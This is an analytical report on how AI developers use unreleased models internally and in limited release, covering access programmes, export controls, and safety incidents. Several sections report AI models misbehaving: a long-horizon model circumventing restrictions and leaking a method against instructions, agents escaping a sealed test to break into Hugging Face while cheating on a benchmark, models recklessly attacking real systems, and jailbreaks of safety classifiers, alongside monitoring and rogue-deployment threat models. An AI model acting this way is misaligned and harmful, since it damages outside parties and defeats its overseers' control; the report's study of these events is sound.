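OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes a general-purpose model built to work by itself for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. A limited group inside the company was using the model under monitoring. During this use, which included an internal evaluation, the model got around restrictions and took actions that its users had not approved. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed the problem.

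OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new tests. It also trained the model to retain its instructions better during long tasks and added a monitor that examines whole sequences of actions, not just individual ones. The monitor can halt a session until the user has reviewed the session. OpenAI then restored limited access, and by the time of the post it had seen no serious circumvention for several weeks.

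The post uses "limited internal use" and "internal deployment" for the same thing. "Research" may be a better term, because access was narrow and OpenAI used what it learned to improve the same model. One of the main incidents also happened during an evaluation, when nobody was relying on the model for ordinary work.

But "deployment" fits most of the evidence better. Under the new safeguards, a user whose session has stopped can inspect it and let the model continue. That option is useful mainly to someone who wants the work finished. OpenAI also presents the episode as proof that a company learns things from deployment that it cannot learn from tests. That argument would make little sense if staff had only been running tests.

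The model then became a research subject again. To check the new monitor, OpenAI reran a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, solely to gather evidence about the model and its safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It gave no catch rate, so outsiders can't verify the improvement. Within weeks, the model had gone from deployment to research and back. The incident during the evaluation shows that research use can have consequences too.

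### The Navier–Stokes run

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, presents a proof that this breakdown can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

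OpenAI had begun training the model behind the proof only on 28 August, and training was still going on. On 1 September its staff heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. OpenAI then began evaluating its model on all the open prize problems and a few other important questions. It set up groups of agents that could exchange messages, run code and read a stored copy of the internet.

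Nearly 100 of these agents took about 50 hours to settle a related question about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without internal friction. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes. The successful group had on the order of 10,000 agents working at once and reached the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started.

There is a good case for OpenAI's word "evaluate". A developer has to find out what a new model can do, and testing a very strong model requires very hard problems. If a problem is unsolved, its solution can't be in the training data. OpenAI says it used the same monitoring and isolation as in all its frontier evaluations. It does not intend to claim the prize, and no product depended on the answer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had heard that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem and was "curious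 if ours could do it too", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*.

The way OpenAI ran the effort supports the other view. Testers normally hold conditions fixed so that they can learn about a particular model, but OpenAI changed them whenever this made a proof more likely. It concentrated on the most promising problem and gave the agents the Euler result to build on. It used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to others. When a further trained version of the model became available, OpenAI switched the agents to it. These choices suggest that OpenAI badly wanted an answer, and they mean the proof is not a clean measurement of any one checkpoint.

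The answer was also valuable in itself, since mathematicians would want the proof whoever had found it. OpenAI executives told reporters that solving the problem had cost "millions of dollars". The programmer Simon Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens (pieces of text) the agents generated across all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the roughly 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million, but the cost of running the unreleased model is unknown.

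People outside the company were also affected. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on closely related questions with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. He publicly asked whether OpenAI had pursued a direction it learned of from their work. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the work before its release, and that the proofs differ significantly. It could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. Regardless of who is right, this research put OpenAI in competition with its own customers, which an ordinary evaluation would not do.

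The effort probably began as research and became deployment after the Euler result. OpenAI first tried its model on a range of problems to see where it did well, then used it on a much larger scale to get one particular answer. The work done by other models was all deployment, because nobody was evaluating them. Codex combined the groups' ideas, and GPT-6 Astra spent 17 hours converting the proof into a form a computer could check.

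A rule that treated every mixed use as deployment would have covered the run, but it would also cover many smaller tests that happen to produce something useful. Kwon and Casper warn that a narrow exemption for research burdens legitimate experiments, while a broad one gives companies a loophole. In this case, the size of the effort would have been a better trigger than its purpose, because few routine tests use 10,000 agents at once.

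### Results that leave while the model stays

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* says the agents that solved the problem ran on a model "not available to the public". The proof is public, and outsiders can check a proof without access to the model that found it, which makes mathematics one of the best sources of evidence about unreleased models. But the evidence is selective. OpenAI tried its model on every open prize problem and announced a solution to one, and because it moved agents away from the others, nobody can calculate a success rate.

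Computers have done more than people to check the Navier–Stokes proof. OpenAI published it with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of an argument. An OpenAI model wrote the Lean version, but the program that checks it does not rely on the model's judgement. Mathematicians still need to confirm that the formal statement matches the prize question, and they want to understand why the proof works.

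Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* reports that Lean had confirmed the proof. In the same article, Gregory Eyink, a mathematical physicist at Johns Hopkins University, doubted that any person had yet verified all of the 166-page paper. The Clay Institute had not accepted the proof when International Business Times published *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* that month. In November, Alex Kontorovich, chair of mathematics at Rutgers University, told the Associated Press that "Navier-Stokes fell". His comment shows growing confidence but is not a formal verdict.

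In October OpenAI published 722 more mathematical manuscripts from the same unreleased model. According to The Next Web, many of them come with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Their reliability therefore varies, and a reader has to assess each result separately.

Alpöge announced in November that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean code with a four-page explanation, and acknowledged he had not yet mastered the mathematics around it. Kontorovich did not understand the proof yet either, but thought that an argument that passes the computer check would very probably convince him too. Hours after the announcement, the Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved, and its president, Martin Bridson, expected the road to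 real understanding to be "long and difficult". The Associated Press identifies the tool only as Claude, so its report does not establish whether the model was unreleased.

Results can also leave the company by accident. During the evaluation that went wrong, OpenAI's long-horizon model found a better way to train a small language model in a public contest, and the method became public against OpenAI's instructions. OpenAI quickly withdrew the entry, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it. One came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest, so a discovery by OpenAI's unreleased model had improved a competitor's model's performance.

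### Why internal use worries researchers

Developers have traditionally concentrated their safety tests on the weeks before release. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025 by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares this practice with crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys. Testing before release works for those products because the main danger is to the customer. But a powerful AI model can harm the public before release, because someone may steal it, an employee may misuse it, or the model may itself pursue goals that its developer did not intend.

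These dangers begin at different times. Theft is possible as soon as useful weights exist, and METR notes that stopping all use of a model does not remove this risk. Employees can misuse a model once they have access to it, for research or otherwise. Sabotage by the model becomes more serious as the company gives it more important work, although METR thinks a model could misbehave even during training. The distinction between research and deployment therefore matters a good deal for sabotage but hardly at all for theft. METR asked developers, at a minimum, to test for dangerous capabilities before "widespread internal usage".

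Stix and colleagues focus on AI systems that help build their successors. Each generation could speed up work on the next, until progress is too fast for people to follow. A scheming system, meaning one that secretly pursued its own goals, could use its role in this work to gain resources or pass those goals on. They also fear that a small group controlling such systems could gain enough power to threaten democratic government. They describe their comparison of internal and external systems as speculative.

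They also argue that a company selling a model invests in safeguards to protect its reputation and keep its customers. That pressure is weaker when the model is used only inside the company, and since safeguards often make a model less capable, staff have a reason to do without them. OpenAI's experience with the long-horizon model partly supports this, because its tests missed serious faults that appeared only when people used the model. But OpenAI also paused the model and rebuilt its safeguards without any pressure from customers, so the remaining incentives evidently have some effect.

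Outside assessments have begun to provide better evidence. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the agents they use internally, which METR published in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how they use them. It concluded that such agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs on its own without people knowing. This finding concerns what the agents could have done, not anything METR caught them doing. It also covers only the four weeks to 16 March, before OpenAI reported the failures of its long-horizon model.

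### How much internal use there is

How far these worries apply depends on how much work companies hand over to AI models, and the published figures on that are hard to compare. In the September mathematics effort, OpenAI's agents sent one another 4.9 million messages in less than a week, but the project was unusual, so the figure is a poor guide to a normal week at the company.

Anthropic's figures cover more ordinary work. According to Charnock and colleagues, the company said that staff used Mythos Preview widely in the later stages of its development and that it made them four times as productive on average. In August, Anthropic reported a much smaller gain in overall research speed, less than a doubling. Both figures can be right, because people may write code four times as fast and still have to wait for experiments to finish. Staff may also overestimate how much a new tool helps them.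 Kwon and Casper cite a 2025 statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. This suggests heavy use, but it doesn't distinguish unreleased models from those on sale, or important code from trivial code.

Charnock and colleagues propose more useful measures. Companies would report what share of their internal inference computing goes to internally deployed models, roughly how many employees have access, and whether agents usually work without human direction for seconds, minutes, hours or days. Charnock and colleagues prioritize the proportion of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews. This proportion is directly relevant to sabotage, because a harmful change that nobody checks could end up in the next model. Companies would report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change.

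Some of this would be awkward to publish because a sudden shift of computing power to internal work could reveal a company's plans and push its rivals to hurry. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest publishing summaries and giving the details to regulators and trusted evaluators. They concede that outsiders would still struggle to verify a company's reports without access to its systems, and they see access like METR's in early 2026 as a way to check them.

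## Limited release and the rules on who may use a model

METR had access to the companies' internal models as an evaluator, but outsiders can also use an unreleased model for their own work. 9to5Mac (2026) reports that in early June 2026 Anthropic was extending access to Claude Mythos Preview to around 200 organisations, two months after saying it did not plan to make the model generally available. The model was in limited release to the organisations that had it, while remaining unreleased to the public.

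Mythos Preview had most features of an ordinary product. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists a price of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, and availability through Anthropic's own service and the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. But members of the public could not sign up for it. A release is limited by rules on who may have the model, what they may do with it, how the developer monitors them and who can end their access.

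### From the leak to Project Glasswing

Some customers were using Mythos Preview before the public knew that it existed. The March leak of Anthropic's drafts, which Fortune reported on the 26th, included close to 3,000 unpublished files. When asked about the draft announcement of Mythos, Anthropic confirmed that "early access customers" were already testing the model (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*). The draft had headings and a publication date, like a page for a planned launch. It proposed giving organisations early access so that they would have "a head start" in securing their software. Anthropic's idea of giving defenders access first therefore predates the leak and the alarm that followed.

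On 7 April Anthropic announced the restricted programme, Project Glasswing. Its eleven named partners were three large cloud companies (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), four hardware makers (Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and Nvidia), two security companies (CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks), the bank JPMorgan Chase and the non-profit Linux Foundation. Other organisations that maintain important software also got the model. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* puts the total at more than 40, whereas Anthropic counts over 40 in addition to the named partners. Anthropic's count agrees better with Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*, which gives nearly 50 at launch and about 150 more in June. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to groups working on open-source software security.

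Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that looks for dangerous abilities in its models, told Axios that Mythos Preview could find "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities". Claude Opus 4.6, the last model Anthropic had released to the public, had found about 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software. Anthropic's Glasswing page gives a lower figure for Mythos Preview, with thousands of vulnerabilities already identified. Both Mythos Preview figures come from Anthropic. Individual finds are more informative, such as a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that would let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it.

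Glasswing's partners worked under lighter controls than later public customers did. *Project Glasswing*, a set of notes on the system card, explains that automated monitors looked for misuse but did not block the partners' requests. Blocking would have defeated the project's purpose, because defenders often have to ask the model to exploit a flaw to find out whether it is serious. Anthropic relied on its choice of partners to prevent harm.

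### Whether Anthropic kept its word

In April, Anthropic wrote that "We do not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available", as quoted by the software company WaveSpeedAI. In the same sentence, Anthropic said its eventual goal was for users to be able to deploy "Mythos-class models" safely and at scale. So it was ruling out general sale of one model for the time being, but hoped to sell others that were equally capable.

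Graham added that the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available. But the leaked draft called the model not yet ready for general release, which implied that it might be ready later. Both statements can be true if Graham meant "formally" strictly, since a draft blog post is not an approved plan.

Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale in June, which was consistent with the April wording and a step towards the announced goal. Anthropic said in the launch post that it had hoped to release Mythos-level capabilities to everyone once its safeguards were strong enough. This fairly summarises the second half of the April sentence but leaves out the first.

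Anthropic's April decision to withhold Mythos Preview from the public protected very little once everyone with access to it could move to Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic described as comparable or somewhat stronger in most cases, at less than half the price. In April, Graham had expected other companies to match Mythos Preview in six to 18 months, but Anthropic itself began selling a model of that class to the public after nine weeks. The partners could keep their lead in finding and exploiting flaws beyond those nine weeks only if the filters on Fable 5 worked.

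### One set of weights, several sets of rules

Fable 5, the public model, and Mythos 5, the restricted one, have the same weights. They differ only in the filters and the rules on who may avoid them. The filters are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check a user's exchange with the model. When they redirect a request to Claude Opus 4.8, the user gets a notice. Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a redirect. In the other sessions, Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5.

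Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin, because if the classifier also blocks requests that are probably innocent, a user who gets slightly past it is still unlikely to reach anything dangerous. This inconveniences honest users. A programmer may get the weaker model while fixing an ordinary bug, and at launch Opus 4.8 handled most questions about biology and chemistry.

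The same weights can support more than two versions of a model. Anthropic planned to give selected biologists a version with the biology and chemistry filters off and the cybersecurity filters on, the reverse of what Glasswing partners had. The questions the model answers would then depend on the user's profession.

An organisation that passes Anthropic's checks to use the restricted version, Mythos 5.2, gets fewer interruptions in the filtered subjects but hardly any extra general ability. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the restricted version scored 75.3% on a test of scientific research tasks, compared with 74.6% for Claude Fable 5.2, and attributes such gaps to tasks that trigger the safeguards.

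This arrangement can fail in two ways that Anthropic would avoid by keeping the model to itself. Someone may gain access under a false identity or with a partner's password, or a user of the public version may trick the classifiers, which is known as jailbreaking. Most jailbreaks unlock one kind of answer, but a universal jailbreak would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour and make Fable 5 close to Mythos 5. An outside bug bounty, which pays people for the faults they find, produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. But the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) made progress towards one during a brief test before the launch, and Anthropic concedes that it probably cannot rule out universal jailbreaks.

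Partly for this reason, Anthropic began requiring all customers, including the public, to accept some of the surveillance that comes with a restricted model. It keeps all traffic to Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability for 30 days, including requests that arrive through other companies' clouds, to look for attacks spread over many requests. It says it will not train new models on this data.

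### How three companies choose their users

Anthropic began by picking its partners and later let organisations apply. By November 2026 it had a Cyber Verification Program for security teams and a Life Sciences Verification Program for researchers. The cyber programme also covers Claude Opus 5.5, an ordinary commercial model, so a security team may apply just to get fewer restrictions on a product it already uses.

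OpenAI aimed for wider access from the start. In April it added tiers to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme and offered users in the highest tier GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on sensitive security work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts this policy with Anthropic's much smaller group. In August OpenAI created two tiers under the name Daybreak, as Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reports. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code and analysing malware. Daybreak Red also allows offensive work, such as breaking into a system to test it with the owner's permission.

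OpenAI controls access to GPT-6 Astra's restricted functions through a setting, whereas Anthropic sells the restricted version of its model under a separate name. Astra refuses fewer security requests if the user's organisation has approval for Daybreak Red, an administrator has enabled the feature and the user has switched it on for that request. The switch is off by default, so one employee can use both the public and the restricted Astra. By the end of November, some Blue users could also get the less restrictive version, but only inside an organisation with Red approval. OpenAI also restricts access to some entire models, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it trained specially for security work and which therefore has different weights from the public model.

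Google opened its Fairwind Program on 2 September with a smaller model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, and more than 650 partners, according to Flynn's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (2026). Four weeks later it announced Gemini 4 Argon and gave Fairwind's defenders a version without cyber guardrails. Google's own teams were also to get this version, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026), so internal deployment and limited release involved the same version. Google was still using feedback from early testers to adjust the guardrails for everyone else, so Argon's limited release was partly a way to finish the product.

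| | Anthropic's verification programmes | OpenAI's Daybreak | Google's Fairwind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible | Security and life-science organisations that pass Anthropic's checks | Individuals and organisations for Blue; approved businesses for Red; separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber | Governments, critical infrastructure operators and major technology platforms, after background checks |
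| Permitted uses | Cyber defence and life-science research | Security work on systems that the user owns or has permission to test; no resale and no use in products for customers | Defence and academic research, such as simulated attacks and malware analysis; no sharing or resale |
| Monitoring | Anthropic keeps traffic for 30 days by default and checks it for misuse | Most other safeguards stay on, and approval brings no exemption from data retention | Partners must track which employees use the model and how; Google says its monitors can stop Argon during a task |
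| Who can end access | Anthropic | OpenAI; an organisation's administrators for their own staff | Google; a partner for its own staff |

The programmes differ most in whom they admit. An individual can apply for Daybreak Blue but needs a paid account, an identity check and a physical security key (a small device that proves who is signing in). Fairwind has no comparable route for individuals. Google tells applicants to contact their Cloud account team, and partners may give access only to internal security, incident response or penetration testing teams.

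In all three programmes the developer can in practice end a customer's access, because the model runs on machines operated by the developer or its cloud partners and customers hold no copy. OpenAI's rules for Daybreak contain no explicit clause on revocation, but OpenAI told existing individual users that they would have to meet the new security requirements by 1 October to keep their access. It also warns that buying a contract does not guarantee approval.

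### Export controls as an access rule

In June 2026, the US government overrode Anthropic's choice of who could use its models. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went on sale, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter placing both under export controls, which require a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad.

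According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The requirement made no exception for allies, so on its face it covered even the British government testers who had examined Fable's safeguards before the launch. Americans could in principle have kept using the models, but the requirement took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody.

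The government acted after it learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, which is a Glasswing partner and also sells Claude through its cloud. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards with prompts that made it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It accepted, however, that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process grounded in technical facts.

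Anthropic later reported that every model it tested could produce the same exploit, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, the researchers had bypassed the safeguards but gained nothing that wasn't already available without doing so. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. It also says that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government's side is harder to assess because, according to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual support to a fear of foreign military intelligence services, but finds no precedent for a worldwide rule on that basis.

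On 26 June a second letter allowed access to Mythos 5 for a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The controls on both models ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards. That order makes sense if the government was worried mainly about who the users were, because Mythos 5 had a short list of known customers, while almost anyone could open an account for Fable 5.

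Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flags harmless coding requests more often. The company promised to give designated government partners expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. It did not describe this promise as a condition for lifting the controls.

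#### What counts as an export

Under US export law, anyone can generally share information or software with foreigners once its developer has published it without limits on passing it on. Models with published weights have benefited from this approach. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), Andrew Reddie, a public policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, points out that these models have so far not been subject to the licensing rule for model weights, since nobody can contain a file once people around the world have it. He adds that the government is not enforcing that rule anyway.

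A model can be generally available without being published in this sense. Millions of people could use Fable 5, but Anthropic had kept the weights. A developer that publishes its weights may therefore face lighter export rules than one that keeps them on guarded servers and can still withdraw the model.

The statute defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, such as a machine or a program. Mayer Brown notes that the June letter did not identify any such item for Fable 5 or Mythos 5. A January 2025 rule, which the government is not enforcing, covered the weights of advanced models. The letter went further and treated the model itself as controlled.

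Under US law, a company that shares controlled technology with a foreign person inside the United States is making a "deemed export", which can require a licence just as sending the technology overseas can. This rule long predates modern AI, and it explains why the letter covered Anthropic's own employees.

Applying these rules to people who only send requests to a model, and never possess its weights or source code, was new. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had concluded that remote use of software in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters doubted the department already had it. By the end of June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued, arguing in part that the department had exceeded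 its authority.

The consequences for customers could be wide. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note from another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, warned companies to look for internal tools that automatically send requests to a controlled model. A foreign employee might use such a tool without knowing which model it uses. Mayer Brown also considers a narrower reading, in which the department was concerned only with the models' offensive cyber abilities and was not claiming power over AI models in general.

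The government can also obtain a limited release without an order. On the day of the second letter, OpenAI began offering GPT-5.6, at the government's request, to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sobhan (2026) also reports the request in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step. A model may be in limited release because of its developer's judgement, a legal order or a government request that the developer is reluctant to refuse.

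### Who gets the head start

Restricted access gives an advantage to those who have it, and most of the first organizations to which Anthropic gave access were already powerful. Ten of Glasswing's eleven named partners are large companies. Two of them, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security services and could presumably serve their customers better than smaller rivals that lack the model. Partners may also gain influence. After the June suspension, Anthropic began drafting an industry standard for judging how serious a jailbreak is, initially with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing members, though it invited others to join. Reddie raises a related worry that governments increasingly leave developers to decide who may use important technology, which makes the developers "de facto gatekeepers" with commercial interests of their own.

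Defenders of restricted access reply that software needs to be repaired before attackers get equally good tools. Four Flynn, a Google vice-president for security, calls this period an "adaptation window". In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, Willison (2026) wrote that Anthropic's restriction "sounds necessary to me". On this view, big companies are on the list because so many people depend on their software. A repair to Linux, which runs on most of the world's servers, also protects businesses that are not part of Glasswing.

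That is a good reason to include the Linux Foundation, Microsoft or Apple, but a weaker one to include a bank, whose repairs to its own systems mainly protect the bank and its customers. It also justifies a delay better than a permanent restriction, because a head start has to end. To justify a lasting tier such as Mythos 5.2, companies need to argue instead that some security work is dangerous in the wrong hands however long defenders have had to prepare. Verification programmes fit that argument better than invitations do, provided small organisations can pass the checks.

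Early access does not resolve the complaint that outsiders cannot check what companies claim. Google says that Argon found a critical flaw that earlier frontier models had missed in healthcare software used by hospitals around the world. Help Net Security notes that Google did not name the software or say whether anyone had fixed the flaw. Secrecy is reasonable while a flaw remains unfixed, but until Google releases the details, outsiders cannot tell how serious the flaw was or whether early access helped.

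A company can publish a lot about a model it restricts. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview is 244 pages long, and *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* describes it as the company's first system card for a model it was not offering commercially. But readers of a system card cannot repeat the tests in it. Partners could repeat some of them, but Daybreak and Fairwind both forbid participants from sharing their access. A partner that doubts a result therefore cannot give an independent researcher access to check it.

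## Whether keeping a model inside the company makes it safe

A company that keeps a model to itself need not worry about stolen partner passwords or jailbreaks by customers, so people easily conclude that an internal model is a safe one. The argument for that conclusion has four premises:

1. Outsiders cannot misuse a model that they cannot reach.
2. The weights, and the means of using the model, stay inside the company.
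3. The model's actions stay inside the company.
4. The effects of its work stay inside the company.

If all four are true, the risk to the public is low.

An attacker who cannot send requests to a model gets no help from it, however weak its filters are. This is close to a truism, but it is a large benefit for a company worried about strangers asking how to attack a hospital's computers. It covers only people who have no access at all, so the argument that keeping a model inside the company makes it safe depends on the claims about what stays inside.

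### Weights, access and who counts as an insider

A company can protect a model's weights well but restrict the model's use badly, or the reverse, because the two jobs need different controls. The weights are files, and the company protects them by limiting who can read or copy them and by watching for large transfers out of its network. It restricts use by controlling who can send requests to a running copy, with accounts, access keys, filters and logs.

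Failures also differ in how long they last. A developer can cancel a stolen access key but cannot recall stolen weights. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei objects to published weights for the same reason. Keeping a model off the market may mean fewer copies in fewer data centres, but the files still exist. A thief may also value a model more if nobody can buy it.

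Anthropic's August Risk Report describes a case of unauthorized access to models whose weights stayed secure. According to The Next Web, a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic obtained an access key and used models outside their assigned work, including the restricted Claude Mythos Preview. They could reach that model for about two weeks, without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took weights or customer data.

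The report also disclosed a much larger gap, which Anthropic had created itself. AI companies pay people to talk to models and rate their answers, then use the ratings in training. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological filters did not run on any traffic on the platforms these people used. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they produced about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging that would have alerted reviewers.

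Outside vendors vetted these workers. Many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the lower tier of attacker that Anthropic plans for, and Anthropic wrote that such a person could probably have got hired. So tens of thousands of people whom Anthropic had not screened counted as "inside the company" for this purpose.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the workers had typed. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, 378 came from exercises in which people tried to provoke harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the exercise transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is somewhat reassuring, but it depends on Sonnet 5 having flagged the right conversations. Anthropic concluded that other, similar gaps were now more likely to exist.

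The gap shows that internal traffic can have weaker safeguards than customer traffic. A company builds its filters with customers in mind, and an exemption for trusted staff can end up covering people the company never decided to trust. The gap affected every model on the platforms, released or not, so it doesn't show that unreleased models in particular lacked protection.

### The Hugging Face break-in

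On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, disclosed a break-in to its systems. AI agents that OpenAI was testing turned out to have caused it.

In its 26 August technical report, OpenAI attributed most of the activity to an "internal-only research model" that it did not intend to release. The research model was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that was also involved. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work well with other agents, and only a few staff used it.

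OpenAI was measuring how well the two models could attack software, using a test environment that was supposed to be sealed. Starting on 8 July, agents got out of the environment and onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of the infrastructure that runs Hugging Face's service. They ran code on 41 of its servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used accounts and systems belonging to other outside parties.

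OpenAI let two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, work on its premises for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. So a model with only a few human users can still be active on a very large scale.

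OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat on a test of 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents that could not solve a task in the intended way looked for the answer online and inferred that Hugging Face might have it. Nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face, and the damage was a by-product of a test meant to make later releases safer.

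### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Anthropic's models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that built the tests, some runs had a live internet connection, although the models were told in their instructions that they had none.

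Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. An internal research model that Anthropic did not plan to release broke into another company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6. The company had missed this incident in July and found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

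Anthropic also withdrew part of its first explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning treated the real internet as a simulation. After more analysis, it decided that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence with a bias towards carrying on. The internal model's decision to stop also looked less reassuring, because the model went on attacking in most of the reruns that Anthropic started from different points in the episode.

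Anthropic describes the internal model as roughly as capable as Mythos 5. This is closer to the Risk Report's description of Model 1 than to its description of Model 2, but Anthropic has not said whether the internal model was either of them.

All of these break-ins happened during research use, so precautions that began only at internal deployment would not have covered any of them. The break-ins are weaker evidence about release decisions, because developers run the same kinds of test on models they plan to sell. They show that an internal model's actions can reach outside the company, but not that the models would have been safer if released.

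The safeguards missing from these tests may also be missing when a company uses a model internally. Both companies had switched off the protections in customers' versions to measure what the models could do. OpenAI later found that using the instructions and surrounding software of the commercial ChatGPT could reduce its agents' tendency to compromise systems during the test more than a hundredfold. It acknowledges that research work often lacks such safeguards. Stix and colleagues argue that developers are under less pressure to add them to a model that is never sold, so such a model may never get them.

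### How an internal model's work gets out

Even when nothing goes wrong, the effects of an internal model's work reach outside the company, because the company uses the model mainly to improve products it will later sell.

An unreleased model can affect people outside the company most directly through the code it writes. The model writes a change, a person or another model reviews it, and the company adds it to software that customers use. If the reviewer misses a flaw, it reaches customers even though they never had access to the model. The Next Web reports that Anthropic says Claude now writes a large majority of the code added to its production software, and Axios reports that Model 2 is heavily used for coding.

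Training data takes longer to have an effect. An unreleased model may write example answers for the next model to imitate, or grade that model's attempts, so a bad habit can persist after the company switches off the model that introduced it.

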